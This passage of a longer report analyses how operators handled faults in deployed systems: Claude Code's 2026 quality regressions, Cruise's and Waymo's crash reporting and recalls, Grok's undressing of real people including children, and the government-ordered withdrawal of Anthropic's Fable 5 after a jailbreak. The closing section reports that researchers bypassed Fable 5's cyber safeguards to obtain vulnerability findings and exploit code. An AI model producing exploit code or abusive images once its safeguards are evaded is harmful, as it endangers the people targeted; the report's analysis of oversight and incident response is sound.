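Privacy rules were another obstacle. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't reported, so they often couldn't read the answers people were complaining about. These limits protect people who paste private code or medical details into a chat, and a few weeks of worse answers is a poor reason to drop them. Anthropic asked users to send examples through the feedback command or the thumbs-down button. It could also run its own test prompts through the live servers without using anyone's private data.

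### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The second set of quality problems came from the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes. These changes also affected two related products, but not customers who called the model directly through Anthropic's API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Effort controls how long the model reasons before it acts. On high, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and in internal tests medium seemed only slightly less capable and much faster. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog inside the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The company made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. It restored high as the default on 7 April and called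 the decision to lower it "the wrong tradeoff".

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. To save work, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of a recent conversation, called a cache, and discard it after a period of inactivity. Anthropic intended Claude Code to delete the old reasoning once when someone returned after more than an hour, because the servers had to process the whole conversation again anyway. Instead, Claude Code deleted the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why it had done things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

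The bug probably also cost users money. Each deletion changed the stored conversation, so the cached copy no longer matched and the servers had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this is why some people used up their allowances faster than expected. It fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after releasing it.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff, many of whom were using a different version from customers to test new features. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug also occurred only after a session had been idle, which Anthropic called a corner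 case. Several customers replied that they routinely left sessions idle for an hour or more. An automated test could have moved the clock forward an hour, continued the session for ten turns and checked that the reasoning was still there. A rise in cache misses might also have revealed the bug without anyone reading a conversation.

The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic released it on 16 April with a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time (*ablation*). On one evaluation, the limit lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the instruction on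 20 April.

With enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance, and Anthropic didn't publish the size of this evaluation. The same drop in two models makes chance less likely. If the 3% drop means three percentage points and a tenth of the answers change between versions, about 900 paired prompts would be enough to detect it. The earlier tests probably missed it because they contained the wrong tasks, so more prompts of the same kind would not have helped.

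Ablation can detect a line that does harm only in combination with others, because the others stay in place during the test. It can miss two lines that do the same harm, because removing either one leaves the other. Testing 50 lines one at a time takes 50 runs, but testing every pair takes another 1,225, so engineers have to guess which pairs matter. Two instructions to be brief would be an obvious pair to try.

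### A repair sequence

The two episodes suggest an order of work for faults of this kind, though some steps can overlap.

1. Confirm the fault. Engineers should reproduce the complaint with the same version, settings and type of server that the user had. In 2026, Anthropic's first attempts failed because its experiments hid the bug.
2. Contain it. A company can move requests away from a suspect server, or switch off a suspect feature, before it knows the cause. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025 when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt the day before it began the rollback. Neither of Anthropic's postmortems describes a stopgap of this kind.
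3. Roll back. This is quick, but it can mislead engineers when faults overlap. When Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, Claude Code was still deleting reasoning, and would be for three more days. Anyone who judged the first repair by whether complaints stopped would have concluded that it had failed.
4. Find the cause. A rollback buys time for this but doesn't replace it, because the same fault can return with the next release.
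5. Test the fix under the conditions that set off the fault, and test separately anything that the fix removes.
6. Notify users. They need the dates, the products affected and the symptoms, so that they can recheck work done in that period.
7. Compensate people who paid for a service they didn't get.

Notification matters most to companies that run Claude automatically. A user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* pointed out that a person at the keyboard notices and corrects a bad answer, but in an automated process the damage may surface only several tasks later.

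InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic announced their removal. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", which differ from the word limits Anthropic had described. Both accounts could therefore be true, since Anthropic may have removed the word limits but left other instructions that work in a similar way.

### What Anthropic promised in 2025 and what recurred

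After the first episode, Anthropic promised three improvements. All of them bear on what went wrong the following spring.

| Promise in September 2025 | Experience in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluations that better separate working versions from broken ones | Weeks of testing missed the harm from the length limit |
| Continuous evaluations on live production systems | Users noticed the deleted reasoning before Anthropic could reproduce it |
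| Faster tools for tracing users' reports while protecting privacy | Engineers needed over a week to find the cause of the deleted reasoning |

A commenter on the Hacker News thread *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* asked why the evaluations promised in 2025 had not caught the new faults. The evaluations probably missed them because Anthropic had designed the tests for its servers, and the 2026 faults were in Claude Code. A test that sends fresh prompts to a live server will pass if the server works, even if the program on a customer's computer is deleting half of the conversation. The lowered effort setting was a deliberate choice, so a test of whether the software worked as intended would not have flagged it.

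There is some evidence that Anthropic got better at handling faults in its servers. The August faults lasted from a few days to a month. When Haiku 4.5 began to give worse answers in November 2025, the company had a fix in place in just under 20 hours, according to the notice in IsDown's *Degraded outputs quality from Haiku 4.5* (2025). This is one case, and perhaps an easy one.

Anthropic's handling of complaints seems to have changed less. In both postmortems, it explained that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. In 2026 it could draw on its experience from the previous summer, when users' complaints had been correct.

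Anthropic's promises in 2026 fit the new faults more closely. More of its staff will use the exact version customers have. For every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the company will run a broad set of evaluations on each model and remove lines one at a time to measure their effect. Changes that might make the model less capable will get a trial period and a gradual rollout. Anthropic is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code, because Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug when it had that context and Opus 4.6 did not. But engineers already knew the code was faulty when they ran that test, and Anthropic didn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises. Another Hacker News commenter pointed out that a code reviewer also can't stop managers from choosing a worse default.

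### Complaints about delay and redress

Anthropic published the second postmortem on 23 April 2026, 50 days after the first of the three changes. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that customers had cancelled subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency and said it had documented the causes in full.

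The company had announced the new effort setting in the product and in its public list of changes, and Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied to critics himself. The most detailed criticism was an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, published under the name of Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. It found that Claude had begun reading less code before editing it, and linked this to shallower reasoning. Cherny replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, that one recent change had only hidden the reasoning from view, which could mislead anyone who analysed stored sessions.

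That was a fair technical point, but the complaint behind the analysis was justified. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) gives the company's explanations as of 14 April, which covered the effort setting, the hidden reasoning and a February feature that lets the model decide how much to think. They did not include the bug that deleted reasoning, which Anthropic had fixed four days earlier. The article also quotes a Microsoft researcher who found Claude Code sloppy even at maximum effort, which the bug could explain but the lower default could not.

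The analysis dates the decline from late February, before any of the three changes in the postmortem, and this early start remains unexplained. The February feature may be responsible, but Anthropic doesn't count it as a fault.

It is also unclear how much worse Claude Code became. The head of one security firm reported a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic measured a 3% fall, but that figure covers only the length limit, so the two are not comparable. Anthropic published no figure for the deleted reasoning. Nolan also cites tests by the company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks and the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%. Those tests show hardly any decline.

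Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made Claude worse to save it. The company stated in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. No public evidence contradicts either statement if "model" means the weights. But in the March decision, the company knowingly gave up some quality for speed and lower token use. Saving time or computation also played a part in at least five of the six problems across the two episodes. A company under pressure to economise will make more changes of this kind, and some will go wrong even if nobody means to make the product worse.

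The critics have the better case on the delay. Anthropic needed time to find the causes, but it could have warned people before it found them. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), the engineering executive Rajesh Jethwa asks for notices on status pages and in the product as soon as a company starts to investigate. Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March, and a short notice then would have spared some customers from searching for the fault in their own code or prompts.

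An early notice can also mislead by playing down the problem. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote in *Model output quality* (2025), its running notice for the first episode, that the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Eight days later, its postmortem gave the peak as 16%. The notice also described the compiler fault as resolved, but on 12 September Anthropic had to add that the fault affected Opus 3 too. It would have been more accurate to say that the fault was fixed on some models and that Anthropic was still checking the others.

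Anthropic gave users little compensation. A Hacker News commenter noted that it had offered no refund or free usage after the 2025 faults. In April 2026 it reset every subscriber's usage limits, which was quick and required no claims process. However, a reset is worth less to people who have used less of their allowance. One subscriber's weekly usage fell only from 25% to 7%, after what they described as two very painful weeks. Another had already moved to a cheaper plan and asked whether they would get anything, and a third wanted refunds for people who had paid for extra usage.

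Anthropic could probably have done better for the people affected by the reasoning bug. Every affected request included an instruction to discard earlier reasoning, so if the company kept records of those instructions, it could have identified the affected accounts and estimated the wasted usage without reading any conversations.

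## Crash reports and software recalls at Cruise and Waymo

Anthropic could decide when to tell customers about Claude's faults and how much to tell them, but companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report serious crashes within days to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They must also file a public account of every safety defect and its repair. Two robotaxi companies ran into trouble under these rules. Cruise, owned by General Motors, left the worst part of a crash out of its reports. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, repaired a fault and filed the paperwork, but its cars continued to pass stopped school buses.

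### The reporting order

American car makers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA does most of its safety work once the vehicles are on the road. Since June 2021 it has required certain companies to report crashes that involve automation. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system*, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A *Level 2* system steers and controls the speed while a human driver watches the road. A crash counts as involving automation if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

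| Deadline | What the company must report |
|---|---|
| Five calendar days | Crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, also crashes after which a vehicle needed towing |
| 15th of the next month | Lesser crashes of automated driving systems, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
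| 15th of the next month | Important new information about a crash from the first row |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, so the company can't wait until it has confirmed the facts or finished investigating. It can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

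In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA opened an investigation and recorded that Waymo had notified it on the day of the crash and filed the required report five days later.

The order names 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), and the agency expects them to report roughly 9,100 crashes a year. The 2025 amendment lightened the order by dropping an earlier one-day deadline and the requirement to report most minor bumps in which another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi. In May 2026 NHTSA turned down requests to add independent verification and to make companies report total mileage and near misses, mainly because of the extra work for companies. The agency sees the order as an early warning of defects and plans to turn it into a permanent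 regulation.

### Investigations and recalls

NHTSA can open a defect investigation in response to crash reports, complaints or news stories. It starts with a preliminary evaluation, during which it can send the company formal questions. It may then move to a deeper engineering analysis and press for a recall. A company that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA even if nobody is investigating.

To recall robotaxis for a software fault, the company sends an update to every affected vehicle and files a public report on the defect, the number of vehicles, the history of the problem and the remedy. It must then send the regulator, NHTSA, eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones, as Ansley, the head of NHTSA's recall management division, reminded Waymo in a letter about a 2026 recall. If the remedy seems not to have worked, NHTSA can open a *recall query*, which may lead to a new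 or wider recall.

### What Cruise's car did, and what Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran her over. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

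Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the dragging to the car's collision software. The software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic, which is usually sensible after a side impact. One of the car's cameras captured the woman's legs, but the system did not keep track of her. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November and changed the software so that they would stay put after a similar crash. It estimated that without the change, such a crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven only about five million miles without a human at the wheel, so even careful testing could easily have missed the fault.

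The failure to disclose was much easier to avoid. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. They planned to rely on the full video to show what had happened, but a poor internet connection disrupted some of the showings, and nobody told the officials what the car had done after it first stopped. Cruise's first written crash reports to NHTSA and its statements to the press also left out the dragging. The press statements stressed, accurately, that a human driver had caused the collision, which made the omission more misleading.

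California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise disputed the DMV's account of what DMV officials had seen, but stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept at least two years of closer oversight, and to pay California's utilities commission $112,500.

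These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise. Losing the permit and the regulators' trust did far more damage. Cruise had an update for the technical fault within five weeks, but the update could not undo the harm from what Cruise had told the regulators. Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. General Motors cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash was probably only part of the reason.

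The current order would not prevent a repeat, because each company still writes its own account of a crash and NHTSA still publishes it without independently checking it. The main deterrent is that other people may have evidence of what happened.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The reporting order could not have prompted the investigation, because no crash had occurred.

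The Atlanta case led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from cameras on its buses' stop arms. Drivers had reported nothing, but the footage showed that Waymo cars had been passing buses illegally since the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By late November the district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

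Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had an instruction not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The instruction was harmless until a software release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to get out of its way.

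Waymo's engineers found the problem in October after noticing that their cars were passing buses more often. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and the fix reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. This was reasonably quick. Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the updates, but five of the 19 violations came after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix.

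That explanation doesn't cover a violation that occurred after 17 November, when Waymo announced that it had fixed the problem. The district showed Waymo the violation on 4 December (Community Impact, 2025). It again asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo again refused. NHTSA had also asked whether Waymo would pause, in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025).

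Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It had finished the software update more than three weeks earlier, and it owned all the cars, so it had nobody to notify. The filing listed 12 traffic citations related to the fault, the last from 14 November. It gave readers no reason to suspect that the violations were continuing.

By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. Waymo had paid its tickets on time, so it knew about the violations, but "the Waymos were not learning".

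### Why the first repair fell short

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes the best-documented later case in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

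The November fix was meant to address cases where a car drove on to clear the way for the bus. In this case the car waited, but a person gave it wrong information. The fix may have worked as designed without preventing the violation. Waymo had repaired one cause, but the district was counting every car that passed a bus, whatever the cause. Some of the August violations probably had other causes too, since the faulty release did not reach most cars until mid-September.

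In December, after declaring the problem fixed, Waymo gathered data on the district's buses, including their light patterns. This suggests that its software also had trouble recognising the signals, though investigators have not yet determined what caused the later violations.

Waymo said in its filing that it had validated the fix before releasing it. A convincing check would also have measured the whole service after release, with real Austin buses, at school hours, and with remote staff assisting the cars. Waymo could have used the district's cameras for this, which had recorded 19 violations in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. If the fix had changed nothing, the chance of two school weeks without a violation would have been about e⁻³, or 5%. Two clean weeks would therefore have been good evidence of at least some improvement, and Waymo could have waited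 for them before calling the repair sufficient.

The cameras recorded five more violations by mid-January, in about five weeks of school. That is one a week, down from 1.5, but if nothing had changed, there would be about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer violations in that period. These figures are rough, because the number of Waymo cars in Austin may also have changed. They give little support to the claim that the problem was solved.

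Much later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA raised a similar concern and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, adds that the agency will examine both the remedy and the causes of the later incidents. A complete repair would have left almost no later incidents, but the fix may still have had some effect, since the period after it may have been longer than the period before.

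Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that this is the company's own claim and that a query is not a finding that the remedy failed. If the claim is right, it is fairly strong evidence that later changes worked, because several school months without a violation would be extremely unlikely at a rate of one a week. This assumes that districts were still checking their cameras and issuing tickets as before.

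### Whether Waymo should have paused

Waymo argued that after the fix its cars handled school buses better than human drivers do. The January case somewhat supports this, because five other vehicles passed the same bus. A pause would also have moved some passengers to cars with human drivers, who may crash more often.

The district still had the stronger case for a short pause. It asked Waymo to stop driving for a few hours on school days until the company could show that the repair worked, and the people at risk were children who had not chosen to ride in a robotaxi. Waymo could also have offered a narrower measure, such as making its cars wait for any stopped school bus even if a remote agent told them to go. The district could write tickets but had no power to order a pause, and Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017.

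The outcome was different in California, where robotaxis need a state permit. Between 1 October and 9 November 2026, Waymo's cars had 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes, none of which caused a collision or injury. On 11 November, the DMV barred the cars from the state's freeways, finding an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. The California halt was Waymo's second there that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), so an earlier repair had apparently not worked on the freeways either.

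Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they could drive into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. This restriction is less satisfying than a repair, but it is much easier to verify, because a car that never enters a freeway can't drive into a closed lane there. Waymo filed a second recall the same day for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled to them.

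### Waymo's overall safety record

None of the school-bus violations that Waymo reported in its recall caused a collision, so they do not raise the very low crash rates that Waymo publishes. Rivers mentions Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and a company spokesperson told The Independent that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Waymo gets such figures by counting the crashes it reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault, and dividing by the miles its cars have driven without a human at the wheel. It compares the result with a rate for human drivers in the same cities, calculated from police records and estimates of total traffic. The company adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for minor injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles,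 Waymo's researchers found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and moderate errors in the adjustments would not close it. But the human drivers in the comparison include drunk people and people in old cars without modern safety equipment, so the figures don't show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober driver in a new car. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and outsiders can't repeat it from NHTSA's data alone because the agency does not collect mileage through the order. NHTSA also warns against using the reports to compare companies and notes that some companies confused the two kinds of automation in earlier reports.

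Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless cars, has long argued that claims about deaths require far more miles of driving than claims about injuries. About 1.26 people die in US traffic per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death (by the statistical "rule of three", three divided by the human rate). Any death would raise the required mileage. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and has since expanded greatly, so this objection is weakening.

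Koopman also argues that a good average safety record doesn't excuse careless driving in particular situations or shifting risk onto vulnerable people. More miles of data won't answer this objection, because a fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers would and still expose children at bus stops to a danger its owner knows about. The average is a good reason to keep robotaxis on the road in general, but it has little bearing on whether they should drive past school buses in Austin during morning pickup.

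### What could carry over to other AI systems

Some parts of this regime would be hard to apply to other AI products. Waymo could tell NHTSA exactly how many vehicles had the fault because it owned them all and knew which software each one was running. A company that serves a chatbot from its own computers could do nearly as well by listing the affected versions, dates and accounts, but a developer that has published a model's weights could not count all the copies in use.

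A crash also leaves evidence outside the company's control, such as an injured person, a damaged car or a police report. The order can therefore use thresholds that need little judgement, such as whether an airbag deployed. But someone who takes bad medical advice from a chatbot may never connect the advice with what happened later. Clear thresholds are easier to write for AI agents that act on computers. A rule could require a report whenever an agent deletes a customer's data without permission or breaks into another organisation's system.

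Waymo builds and runs its own cars, but most AI products involve several companies. NHTSA's order already requires each company that shares responsibility to report a crash or make sure another has, and to file separately if it knows something materially different. The same rule would suit a model developer, a cloud host and a hospital that together provide a chatbot.

Similar deadlines could apply to AI developers with little change. A developer could report an allegation within days and correct the details later, without waiting for a finished postmortem. The recall filing is also a good template, because it ties a fault to particular software versions and dates, and a regulator can reopen the case if the repair fails. European and American laws already impose some reporting duties on developers of general-purpose models, though their thresholds differ.

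Anyone who copies the order should reconsider its exclusion of near misses. The order did not require Waymo to report any of the Austin violations, which came to light because a school district had cameras and reviewed its footage. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes about two hours, so reporting all 24 violations would have taken about 48 hours. The agency's worry about the burden is reasonable if companies must report every sudden stop, but a regulator could keep the burden low by choosing a few kinds of dangerous event that companies must report even when nobody is hurt.

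## Restricting systems already in use, from Grok's image editing to Anthropic's models

California restricted Waymo's cars before the company had a lasting fix, and companies that host AI models can choose from a wider range of restrictions. Two cases in 2026 were mishandled. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI restricted Grok's image editing too late and piecemeal, while the US government acted too hastily, making Anthropic withdraw two models within hours over a fault whose seriousness is still disputed.

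### From warnings to withdrawal

The times in this table are rough. They assume that the company hosts the system and has kept the earlier configuration.

| Measure | What it stops | What honest users lose | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Accidental harm to people who read it | Almost nothing | Minutes |
| Output filter | Requests or answers that resemble known harms | Harmless requests that look similar | Minutes to switch off, weeks to retrain |
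| Usage limit | Some of the volume, but no particular act | Heavy use, or all use for people who can't pay | Minutes |
| Age or identity check | Use by children, and some anonymous misuse | Privacy, and access for people without documents | Minutes, but the company may still hold the data |
| Regional block | Use from one territory, unless people disguise their location | Access for everyone there | Minutes |
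| Switching off a feature | Every use of it in the products covered | The feature | Minutes to a day |
| Withdrawing the model | Everything it does on the company's servers | All work that depends on it | About a day, or weeks if a regulator must agree |

Filters need the most judgement, because the company has to decide how many harmless requests to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign, a buffer it calls a safety margin. A *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, may then reach only the harmless material in that margin.

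The margin can lead a filter to block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and nearly 20,000 harmless ones, or about 200 harmless requests for each harmful one. Anthropic reduces the disruption by sending blocked requests to a weaker model, so users still get an answer.

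Regional blocks are a poor fit for products whose output can be shared across borders. A person in a country without the block can make a picture of someone in a country that has it, then post the picture where people in both countries can see it.

### Grok and the undressing of real people

xAI develops the chatbot Grok, and X offers it to users of its social network. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and have it undress them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, recounts that people did this to children too, and that some of the pictures showed children in sexualised positions or suffering physical harm.

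Outsiders can only estimate the scale. Nolan (2026) reported in January that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. Vergnolle gives a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which she takes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, without explaining how the group arrived at it.

Researchers often estimate such totals by classifying a random sample and scaling up. If they found 50 images of children in a sample of 10,000, drawn from 4 million, they would estimate a total of 20,000. The true number could be from about 15,000 to 26,000 because of sampling error alone, and people may disagree about the age of someone in a generated picture. But even a tenth of the reported number would have justified switching the feature off.

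X introduced its restrictions in three steps:

- **Early January: a warning.** X announced that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The feature stayed on.
- **9 January: a usage limit.** Grok began telling users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. *Elon Musk's X Partially Restricts Grok's Image Editing Amid Deepfake Controversy* (2026) reports that this applied only to people who tagged Grok in a post, and that its other editing tools stayed open to every X user.
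- **14 January: a filter and a regional block.** X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. As DW reported, it also began to block some image generation by location.

Limiting Grok's image editing to paying subscribers was a poor choice. It reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool, and payment details might help the police trace offenders, but subscribers could still undress strangers in photos. People who wanted free, harmless edits, such as a cartoon of their cat, lost access. X could have blocked edits to images of real people on the first day and kept other edits available.

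Journalists soon reported gaps in the January filter. The day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that Grok could still undress people, and TechSpot cited reports that the restriction was easy to bypass. Tsimitakis (2026), in *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes*, added that the feature was reportedly still available in other applications. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found such images still on the platform.

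These reports show that the restrictions failed in some cases, but not how often. A filter that stopped 95% of attempts would still leave plenty of examples for a reporter to find, and hosting old images is a different fault from making new ones. A better test would send the same few hundred requests through every product that contains Grok, before and after each change. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, planned tests for February and March using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Ofcom's latest public update on the case, from October, gives no results.

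X says that the people who make illegal images are responsible for them, and that it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Those users share the blame. But X could have stopped all of them at once, and punishing them one by one does not remove pictures already in circulation. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, welcomed the January changes but objected that protection had again come after the abuse. A shortage of staff may have contributed to the delay. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users.

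### What regulators have done about Grok

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews. X introduced its first restriction on the deadline, so the pressure probably helped. At 2,000 images an hour, the low end of "thousands", Grok would have made about 190,000 in those four days.

The formal case has moved much more slowly. Ofcom opened it on 12 January, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still lists it as open, with no finding on whether X broke the law. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, a fault unrelated to the Grok reports, and X fixed this at once. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing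 harm, it can also ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* reports that Ofcom's powers under the Online Safety Act do not let it include xAI in the investigation. Ofcom can therefore question X, which deployed Grok, but not xAI, which developed it.

The European Commission's case against X was also still pending on 3 December 2026. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their risks every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the week of 3 December, but she doubts that new rules are the best answer when regulators have yet to enforce the old ones. Neither case had produced a finding after eleven months,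 which supports her view.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off all foreign nationals from both versions, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic.

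Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for everyone. The restriction applied only to some people, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both sides' accounts:

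- David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. By this account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model and used export controls only after Anthropic refused.
- Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known.

There are other explanations too. 9to5Mac cites an Axios report that the administration had already tried and failed to stop the release. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

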